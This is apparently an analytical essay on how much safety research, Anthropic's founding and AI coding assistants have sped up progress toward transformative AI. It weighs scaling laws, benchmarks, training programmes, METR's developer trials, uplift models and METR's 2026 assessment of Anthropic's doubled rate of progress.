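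The three-month figure is a rough upper limit on the direct effect, because without Anthropic, many of its staff and much of its money would have gone to its rivals, who would be further ahead than they are. The limit doesn't cover competition, though, and the case for an effect there is probably stronger than it was in 2023, because companies have to respond to a leader's products when they could ignore a follower's. But Karnofsky's argument that a field with many strong companies would be under competitive pressure even without Anthropic has also become stronger. Critics can point out that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled, while defenders can reply that its chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, which few people would have noticed if his company were small.

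simeon_c's argument about Claude 3 shows how little the later record can settle. In 2024 he guessed that Claude 3 would bring forward OpenAI's next generation of models by about three months, and that the effect on AGI would be larger than that, because each release speeds up the ones after it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3. If he was right, it would otherwise have come out in November. Nothing about the August date makes that more or less likely, and more release dates of the same kind would not help.

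OpenAI's internal records might show whether Anthropic affected the date of a launch. If managers moved a launch after seeing Claude, that would be good evidence that it did. But the managers would also have been watching Google, and a memo about why they hurried would not show how long they would have waited with one fewer competitor.

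## Safety research, forecasting and public warnings

Several of Anthropic's founders had earlier worked together in a safety team at OpenAI on scaling laws, the finding that a language model improves by a predictable amount as its developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Their results helped persuade OpenAI to build much larger models. Critics also object to other work meant to reduce the risks of AI, including tests of what models can do, public warnings about superhuman AI, and programmes that train safety researchers. Such work may bring transformative AI (TAI) closer by showing people what to build or convincing them that it is possible.

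### Scaling laws as a forecast

OpenAI researchers published the scaling laws in January 2020. For computing power, the relationship was roughly

L = k / C^0.05

where L measures how badly the model predicts the next word, C is the computing power spent on training and k is a constant. Ten times the computing power cuts L by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. These gains look small, but they came reliably across a wide range of sizes. A company could train a few small models, draw the curve and estimate how good a large one would be before paying for it.

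In a conversation Anthropic later published, its co-founders explained why they had done this. One said the scaling work belonged to the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI, "because we thought that forecasting AI trends was important" for getting people to take safety seriously. The founders also wanted bigger models because the existing ones were not smart enough to train with RLHF.

OpenAI also had a Foresight Team, which estimated that the best AI systems of 2020 used about 300,000 times more computing power in training than those of 2012, and that better algorithms had made systems 25 times more efficient at the same tasks. Both figures appear in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, an interview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

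A forecast that worries a policymaker can also encourage an investor. Suppose a company could spend $50 million to train an unusually large model that would earn $200 million if it worked. If managers give it a 20% chance of working, the expected revenue is $40 million and they don't build it. If a forecast raises their estimate to 60%, the expected revenue is $120 million and they do.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. According to Hao, many researchers there doubted that Amodei's plan for GPT-3 would work. She also reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo arguing for larger language models. DeepMind gave the idea more resources after GPT-3 came out. According to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, the company underestimated scaling laws in about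 2019 and fell behind for a while.

Publishing the scaling laws probably accelerated AI much less than building GPT-3 did. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported similar curves in 2017, and few companies rushed to act on them. Google held back even after GPT-3. So the case for a large acceleration depends mainly on the forecasts having convinced OpenAI itself, and nobody seems to have measured that effect.

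It is also unclear how far the forecasts achieved their original purpose. The founders recalled a 2023 meeting at the White House where officials told them the government was now paying attention. ChatGPT, which had been out for months by then, is a more obvious explanation for that attention than a graph from 2020.

### Evaluations as targets

Safety researchers also build evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy depends on such tests. Amodei told his co-founders that he and Christiano first discussed the idea for the policy in late 2022. They considered a single cap on model size that would hold until researchers had solved certain safety problems, then replaced it with a series of thresholds, each with its own tests.

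A good test can also help developers improve a model. They try many small changes and keep the ones that raise the score, which works only if the score is precise enough. If a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, chance typically moves its score by about 5 points, so an improvement of 2 points is easy to miss. With 10,000 questions, chance moves the score by about half a point, and the same improvement is much easier to detect. Developers can also train on tasks of the same kind, as long as a computer can mark the answers.

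One of Epoch AI's critics on LessWrong argued that the group accelerates AI by telling investors how much money is at stake and by building benchmarks for developers to aim at. The critic found this odd because some of Epoch AI's funders worry about the risks of AI. The group's director replied that it accepts some trade-offs for the sake of better evidence. The director's examples were FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and a paper on training a model across several sites, both of which "plausibly speed up AI development".

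OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to a large part of it. In 2025, three former Epoch AI researchers founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds training tasks for AI agents. Epoch AI's director favoured slightly faster development, partly so that family and friends could benefit from AI. Someone with that view would not see a small acceleration as much of a drawback.

How much time a benchmark saves depends on what companies would have used instead. If a benchmark makes 5,000 staff at frontier companies 1% more productive for a year, and progress rises with the square root of their effort, the field gains about two days. If the companies would have built an equally good test within three months, the gain is about half a day. The second figure seems more realistic for a public benchmark of mathematics or coding, because frontier companies have strong reasons to test skills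 that customers pay for. They have less reason to build tests for deception or knowledge of biological weapons, but those tests are also less useful as targets for improving a product.

A benchmark can also attract money and attention. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, produces some of the field's best-known charts. One LessWrong commenter thought its founder, Beth Barnes, underestimated how much METR contributes to acceleration. Charts don't always have this effect. In 2014, one of Anthropic's co-founders, then a journalist, tried to publish stories with graphs of rising scores on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, and people thought he was "completely mad".

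### Early writing about superhuman AI

Public warnings may have had a larger effect, because they reached people who went on to found companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was among the first to warn that superhuman AI could be catastrophic. In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, according to DT Next. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes him as a key influence on the effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the money for AI safety.

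Warnings can lead people to build AI because they include a claim about what AI can do. In the Anthropic conversation, one co-founder argued that people worry about safety only if they think AI could become very capable, and recalled that AI researchers in the mid-2010s tended to avoid ambitious claims of any kind. Someone who believed AI could become very capable but doubted the danger, or who thought a careful company could avoid it, had a good reason to start an AI company.

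The two companies differ in how much this seems to have mattered. Business Insider reported that Thiel invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet him and, knowing that Thiel loved chess, opened with a remark about bishops and knights. A founder this determined might well have found money elsewhere. But investing in such a company was unusual in 2010, which was partly why Thiel liked it. By late 2012 he thought the field too expensive and too mainstream, and stopped investing in it. If the field was mainstream by then, other investors might have been only a couple of years behind him.

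For OpenAI, the main evidence is Altman's remark, which is a compliment and doesn't show what he and his co-founders would have done if Yudkowsky had never written anything.

In 2023, LessWrong users tried to estimate how much people worried about AI risk had accelerated AI by helping to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One estimated around five years in expectation. Another gave only about a 3% chance that it was more than a decade, and expected chips to become cheap enough within ten years that somebody would try the same things anyway. A third said they had thought people believed the figure was 10 to 40 years.

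The most detailed argument for a smaller figure came from a commenter who distinguished when serious work on general AI starts from when it succeeds. In the commenter's example, the warnings brought the start forward by ten years. Without them, demand from gamers would still have funded better graphics chips, so researchers who started later would have had much more powerful hardware and made the easy discoveries much faster. The commenter expected that world to reach AGI less than four years after ours.

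Christiano's guess about overhang leads to a similar answer. If a field makes up half to two thirds of any lost time, a ten-year head start is worth 3.3 to 5 years. But he was talking about a one-year slowdown in 2023, and ten years is far outside that range. The commenter's argument also fails if progress depended mostly on a long sequence of ideas, each dependent on the one before, because cheap chips would not have helped much.

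Newer warnings probably accelerate AI less, since investors and researchers already take the possibility of AGI seriously. One commenter estimated that Yudkowsky's share of the discussion was much larger in 2008, when most people dismissed the subject. Another thought the problem remained, because most researchers now discuss AGI only because it is socially acceptable, and people who think independently about what comes next still provide the plan that others follow. This commenter believed that Anthropic's staff had taken the idea of AI improving itself more seriously than their rivals did, and that this had helped them catch up.

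Warnings can also lead to rules that slow AI down. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how ControlAI, which campaigns for binding regulation, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 have supported its campaign. That support is far short of a law, but an estimate based only on founders and funders leaves out this kind of effect.

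### Programmes that train safety researchers

The number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, according to *Building the field of AI safety*. Training programmes, university groups and conferences brought in many of them. Some later joined frontier companies, so critics worry that the programmes also supply people who shorten timelines.

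Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, argued that far more people should run such programmes. Bergal works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, on a team that gave away over $150 million in 2025. In 2023 the team asked several hundred people in or near the field to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Unprompted, 60% named something the team had funded, and a quarter named university groups.

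The survey is good evidence that the programmes change careers, though the team was evaluating its own grants and chose people who already seemed promising. Some of the careers involve frontier companies. One graduate of Harvard's student safety group now works on alignment at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the early definition of AI acceleration, went through the MATS research programme in 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

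In the comments on Bergal's post, one reader asked how many people the programmes send into capabilities work. Another replied with a hypothetical example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers then falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The real split was much more favourable. In MATS's survey of its alumni, 49% worked on alignment or AI control, another 29% did alignment research independently, and 1.4% worked on capabilities. Someone at MATS later gave a less favourable ratio from long-term career data, with eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in a capabilities job, but thought one new safety researcher might make up for 100 new capabilities researchers, or at least 10.

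Adding people to both groups speeds up capabilities, and so shortens timelines, even if the ratio improves. The table shows the estimated speedup when 500 graduates enter a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers, assuming progress rises with the square root of their number.

| Share of graduates who do capabilities work | Number of people | Extra progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 7 | 3 hours |
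| 1 in 9 | 56 | 1 day |
| Half | 250 | 4.5 days |

The graduates who stay in safety may speed up capabilities more than those who switch. If 78% of the 500 do safety work and, as Christiano's defender guessed, each speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher does, those 390 people have the same effect as 39 capabilities researchers. That is over five times as many as the seven who switched.

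A critic in the 2026 discussion went further and questioned what counts as safety work. Much of it makes current models behave reliably, which also makes them more useful, but the methods may fail on systems far smarter than people. If so, some jobs counted as safety work should be counted as capabilities work. Whether the objection applies to a particular researcher depends on the work they do, not their job title.

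The most serious charge came from a commenter who said that the effort to get talented people to care about AI risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their founding counts as a result of that effort, the commenter said, the effort has probably done much more harm than good so far.

Habryka, who had estimated the effect of ChatGPT's launch, thought this was plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames the effort for the companies must also credit it for a movement that had long worried publicly about these dangers and that people now turn to for guidance. He thought this benefit might outweigh the harm from acceleration. A defender of the programmes agreed, and doubted that a world without the movement would have used its extra time well, since it would have faced the same risks "more blindly". The defender also expected future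 acceleration to be much smaller, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk now work on AI.

Another commenter expected Anthropic's shareholders to give a lot of money to AI safety soon. If they do, anyone who blames the movement for Anthropic also has to credit the movement with those donations.

Habryka thought some training programmes were predictably very good and others predictably very bad. His rough test was whether a programme sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or to jobs helping others understand what is happening. This test is more useful than a verdict on training programmes as a whole, because funders can act on it.

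### Dividing credit among necessary causes

The argument over blame and credit is partly about arithmetic. Suppose a company brings TAI forward by 12 months, and its founders needed both a writer who persuaded them and a funder who paid them. As with the causes of ChatGPT's launch, removing either one removes the whole effect. The writer and the funder therefore each accelerated TAI by 12 months, but the two figures can't be added.

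The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit into shares that add up to the total. It averages the change each contributor makes on arrival over every possible order of arrival. The writer changes nothing by arriving before the funder and adds 12 months by arriving after, so the writer's share is 6 months. The funder's share is also 6 months.

The shares change if one cause is easier to replace. Suppose that without the writer, the funder would eventually have found other founders, and their company would have brought TAI forward by 4 months.

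| | Company needs both | Funder alone gives 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the writer | 12 months | 8 months |
| Effect of removing the funder | 12 months | 12 months |
| Writer's Shapley share | 6 months | 4 months |
| Funder's Shapley share | 6 months | 8 months |

The effect of removal is the right number for someone deciding what to do. If the funder is going to pay anyway, a writer who stays silent delays TAI by 8 months, and using the 4-month share would make the decision look half as important as it is. A group deciding together should use the total of 12 months. Shapley shares are useful mainly for dividing praise, blame or compensation afterwards.

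Judging a project by its share of credit and blame can make a beneficial project look harmful. Suppose the early warnings were necessary for both a company that did 10 units of harm and a safety movement that did 15 units of good. Without the warnings, neither would have existed, so the warnings did 5 units of net good. That remains true if the company had two necessary causes and the movement had four, including the warnings in each case. But if each cause gets an equal share, the warnings are assigned 5 units of harm and only 3.75 units of good.

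Habryka is therefore right to demand consistent counting, but that doesn't decide whether the warnings did more harm than good. The answer depends on how large the harm and the good were, and on what the real world is compared with. Critics who regret the founding of OpenAI often compare the real world with one that had the safety movement but not the company, while defenders of the warnings compare it with a world that had neither. The critics' comparison is right for judging the decision to found OpenAI. The defenders' comparison is right for judging the early warnings, unless the warnings could have produced the movement without also inspiring the founders.

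### Withholding results

Safety researchers who fear that their work will shorten timelines can withhold their results. MIRI has long kept some of its ideas secret. Some alignment researchers have warned that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can help developers make models more capable.

One forum writer argued that this caution does more harm than good. If worried people avoid AI companies, the companies carry on with fewer employees who care about the danger. If they avoid publishing, other safety researchers learn more slowly. The writer thought most people would do better to stop worrying about timelines and concentrate on making AI safer. The writer also thought that fear of doing harm leads people to trust vague stories about how a paper might speed up AI while doubting equally vague stories about how it might help.

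A rough calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose publishing a result saves 5,000 days of one person's work in safety and the same amount in capabilities. Spread over 1,000 safety researchers, that puts their field five days ahead. Spread over 10,000 capabilities researchers, it puts theirs half a day ahead, or a quarter of a day if research accounts for half of all progress. Withholding the result would give up five days of safety progress to gain a quarter of a day before TAI arrives. Withholding breaks even only if the result saves about 20 times as much work in capabilities as in safety.

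That threshold falls if time close to TAI is especially valuable. If a day then is worth five days now, a result has to be only four times more useful to capabilities to reach the threshold. A discovery that makes training much cheaper could easily do so. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would find the result soon. If others would, publishing it shortens timelines by less, and withholding it delays safety progress by less.

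An alignment researcher who replied to the writer accepted many of the drawbacks of secrecy but rejected the conclusion. Some actions shorten timelines slightly for a large benefit, while others shorten them a lot for a small one, and nobody can tell them apart without considering their effect on timelines. The researcher's best case for secrecy was an idea that, if true, somebody will have to discover on the way to AGI. A safety researcher can keep working on the idea privately and publish the work that depends on it once somebody else has published the idea. Safety seems to lose little by waiting in this case, as long as the work isn't needed sooner. The alignment researcher makes these decisions one at a time, finds them stressful, and never learns whether they were right.

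Withholding research avoids speeding up other developers only if it also hides the fact that the research succeeded. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version until November because it feared misuse. One of Anthropic's co-founders remembers getting the model to write fake news articles and telling Amodei that "this stuff actually works". Other developers learned the same thing from the announcement, months before they could use the full model. In 2026, Anthropic went further and redacted evidence about its own rate of progress on the grounds that it could speed up competitors.

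## AI coding assistants and the speed of research

By 2026, AI agents were writing most of the code at some of the companies that build AI. Tools like these could bring TAI forward by much more than one engineer's side project could. An obvious way to measure their effect is by how many times faster a person works with them, a ratio researchers call uplift. But even if every AI researcher had an uplift of 2, AI progress would not be twice as fast, because research also needs computing power and part of the progress comes from training larger models.

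### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of uplift, which METR ran with the AI tools available from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, that took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

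Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut the time per task by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The range of uncertainty ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown might have been tiny, but a saving of 20% was very unlikely.

The programmers already knew their projects well, which left less for an assistant to add. The projects were also large, averaging over a million lines of code, and the tools often made mistakes when working on them. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Earlier experiments had found large time savings, including 56% in one where people wrote a very basic web server, but that is a small, standard program that appears many times in AI models' training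 data.

Because AI can raise other measures without making anyone more productive, Becker and colleagues timed tasks that the programmers had chosen in advance. In their trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so anyone counting lines would have concluded that the tools were working.

The tools used in the trial are now out of date. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might already help people on small or unfamiliar projects, and that better models might soon help the same programmers. The gap between perceived and measured speed is still relevant because many later figures are self-reported, including the uplift of about 4x that Anthropic's researchers estimated for themselves in a 2026 poll.

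### Why the follow-up was hard to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers in 4% less. Both results were compatible with no time saved, since the uncertainty ranges ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

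METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and a pay cut to $50 an hour made recruiting harder. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Leaving out of a trial the few tasks where AI helps most can hide most of its benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten tasks take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the programmer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

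Some programmers also ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. One programmer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found an average speed gain of 6%. The gain was 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the programmer whom AI helped most. This supports METR's worry, since the missing tasks are mostly ones where people expected AI to save a lot of time.

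METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, a fixed set of required tasks, and trials that assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option would stop people from holding back tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit those who rely on AI most. The people missing from these trials probably resemble the staff of frontier companies more than the remaining participants do, so the trials provide little evidence of uplift at the companies that matter most for timelines.

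### Eight times as much code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code each engineer merged into the company's main codebase per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

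Even if the new code were as good as the old, eight times as much code would not mean eight times as much research. Suppose a researcher spends half of the week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If an AI tool made coding instant and changed nothing else, a project that took a week would take half a week. The researcher could finish twice as many projects, which is the most that faster coding alone could achieve.

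In general, if coding takes up a share β of the time and becomes g times faster, output rises by a factor of

U = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

If coding takes up half of research time and becomes eight times faster, research as a whole becomes only 1.78 times faster, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, as its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

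The limit of 2 assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If so, a researcher who finishes at most twice as many projects also writes at most twice as much code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much, so either much of the new code adds little or they have changed how they work.

Researchers can change how they work by using cheap code in place of other effort. Someone who used to spend a day deciding which of five experiments to run can now have an agent write the code for all five. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the two can't replace each other at all, and the formula above applies. As σ rises, output becomes

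U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

If coding is half of the work and becomes instant, this formula limits the increase in a researcher's output to a factor of 2 at σ = 0 and 4 at σ = 0.5, with no limit when σ is 1 or more. A forecaster who believes that instant coding would at most double a researcher's output must therefore also believe that running more code could not replace any of the researcher's other work.

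### What the code implies about uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this model in July 2026 to estimate the uplift implied by the eightfold rise. He assumed that coding was half of the job before AI, that AI helped with nothing else, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. The simplest case is σ = 1, where output is the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83.

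The answer hardly changes with σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Most that instant coding could raise output | How much faster coding must be to explain 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | no limit | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | no limit | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

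If code easily replaces other work, people spend more of the week coding, so a fairly small gain in coding speed is enough to produce eight times as much code. If code is a poor replacement, people move towards other work, and only an enormous gain in coding speed could produce that much. Such a gain frees up a lot of time, so the uplift is about the same in both cases. Kwa also allowed for AI helping less with the most important code, which lowers the range to between 2.3 and 2.7, and settled on about 2.5.

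Kwa says that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. The strongest reason for doubt is that the new code may be worth less per line. In the 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same purpose, which is near the middle of that range, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also use agents to write things that nobody would have bothered with before, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is barely worth having, the eightfold rise in code is worth only about a 2.7-fold rise, and uplift is 1.6. Some of the code also goes into Anthropic's products, which may earn money without helping research.

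Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter. He doubts that newer models are much wordier than the ones they replaced. His argument about wordiness is convincing, but the amount of barely useful code could easily have grown as agents became easier to direct.

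Kwa's assumption that coding makes up half of the job deserves as much attention. He chose one half because it was roughly the median answer when he asked people, and said that a fuller analysis should vary it. In the simplest version of his model, uplift is 8^β, where β is the share of a researcher's time that coding took up before AI. Uplift therefore exceeds 2 only if that share was more than a third, and at a quarter it is 1.7. Uplift could also be higher than he estimates, because AI probably helps with more than code. If AI makes the other half of the work 1.3 times faster, uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.2.

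### Tasks that agents finish alone

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the type of work, with rates of 79% for watching over a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

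OpenAI acknowledged that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers ask agents to do, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Programmers in METR's trial withheld the tasks best suited to AI, which made AI look worse. OpenAI's researchers may be learning which tasks to give agents, which would make the agents look better. If the researchers are instead giving them harder tasks, the agents have improved more than the figures show.

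A success rate also doesn't measure the time saved, because people have to explain the task and check the result. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and describing it to an agent and checking the answer takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 23%, the average task takes 2.8 hours, a saving of 6%. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%, so doubling the success rate increases the time saved nearly fivefold. If describing and checking take an hour and a half, the average at 46% is 3.1 hours, which is slower than working by hand.

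The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. A post titled *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that the gains for now come from people and AI working together, with AI writing code, catching bugs and monitoring experiments while people supply the ideas. If so, a company could speed up its research a great deal even if its agents remained poor at working alone.

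Naam used the same data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to calculate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, far shorter than forecasts based on benchmarks had implied. This is good evidence against those forecasts of what agents can do alone, but weaker evidence about how much agents help researchers, since a researcher who can easily check an agent's work doesn't need it to succeed 80% of the time.

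People still supplied most of the important ideas. According to Infobae, the researchers who handled the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every core idea behind it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a few months later, some researchers described ideas they had worked out in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. If ideas are the bottleneck, the limit on how much AI can speed up research depends on how soon people stop supplying most of them.

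### From uplift to a date

Turning any of these measures into an acceleration takes several more steps. The first is to allow for computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of a company's research is roughly

(researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in research compute)^0.45

An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times faster if computing power stays the same. Research is only part of AI progress, which also comes from companies spending more on the final training of their models. The table assumes that research accounts for half of progress, that all frontier companies have the same uplift, and that the uplift lasts for a year.

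| Researcher uplift | Speed of research | Speed of AI progress | Time gained in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.8 months |
| 2.5 | 1.66 times | 1.33 times | 3.9 months |
| 2.83 | 1.77 times | 1.39 times | 4.6 months |
| 3.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 6 months |

Merged code is the easiest measure to use in this calculation because Kwa's model converts it into uplift, though the result depends on his assumptions. The calculation can also use the follow-up trial, but only by treating AI researchers as if they were open-source programmers. An 18% time saving makes coding 1.22 times as fast. If coding is half of the job and can't replace other work, uplift is 1.10, and a year at that uplift is worth about 10 days.

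OpenAI's completion rates can't be used in this estimate without data on how long people spend checking the work and what happens after a failure. A survey in OpenAI's November report is more useful. It asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone willing to give up 40% of headcount thinks that 60 people with agents are as good as 100 without, an uplift of 1.67. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes research 1.32 times faster, while the answer about computing power gives 1.17. Together they imply a gain of one to two months a year, about a quarter to a half of what Kwa's central estimate implies. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, made by people with the same difficulty in judging their own productivity as METR's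 programmers, but they do compare agents directly with staff and computing power.

Estimates of how much coding assistants speed up research also have to exclude the effect of growing computing power. Kwa estimates that research compute triples every year, which by the same formula would make research about 1.6 times faster without AI help. OpenAI reported that its researchers were running more experiments than ever in August 2026, but also that they had far more computing power than in 2025. Agents use some of that power, which leaves less for experiments.

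If each advance makes the next one harder to find, some of the time gained will be lost before TAI arrives, as with the small coding project. But a faster field also builds better assistants sooner. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's staff were merging only 2.5 times as much code as before, so uplift there seems to have risen quickly since then, and one quarter's figure is a poor guide to a whole year.

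The answer depends most on which world is used for comparison. The table compares a world with AI coding assistants to one where nobody has them, but almost no decision a company faces could bring about the second world. If Anthropic had never built its coding agent, its researchers would have used another company's. Suppose that alternative had given them an uplift of 2.2 instead of 2.5, and that the same were true across frontier companies. The better tool would then have brought TAI forward by about three weeks for each year of use, compared with nearly four months for coding assistants as a whole.

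## Anthropic's doubled rate of progress, 2025 to 2026

Another way to find out whether AI is speeding up research is to test whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR do this with its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI.

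### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for Anthropic's models, including three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. They also saw figures on training compute, headcount, merged code, spending on AI agents and improvements in algorithms, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

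METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can examine the argument from test scores, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the rest. Much of the omitted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff still disagreed about some of it at the end.

### From test scores to a rate

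The scores come from an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. A single benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly, but an index can keep rising as harder tests replace easier ones. Epoch AI publishes the original, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, from public and internal tests, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

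METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year before) = 1.9

In April 2026, Anthropic put its earlier pace at about 15.5 points a year. A pace 1.9 times as fast would be about 29 points a year, and METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times gives a range of 23 to 43 points. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press, quotes METR as writing that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

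METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for noise in the scores but not for the chance that the index is a poor measure of progress.

Anthropic's earlier estimates of the speed-up were lower, at least 1.5 in its September report on Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that there was one jump in the spring and no lasting change of pace.

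### How firm the figure is

METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and got speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most were close to 2, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Some spread is unavoidable when only a few models have appeared since the change. Anthropic's own calculation in April was much less stable. It found that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6.

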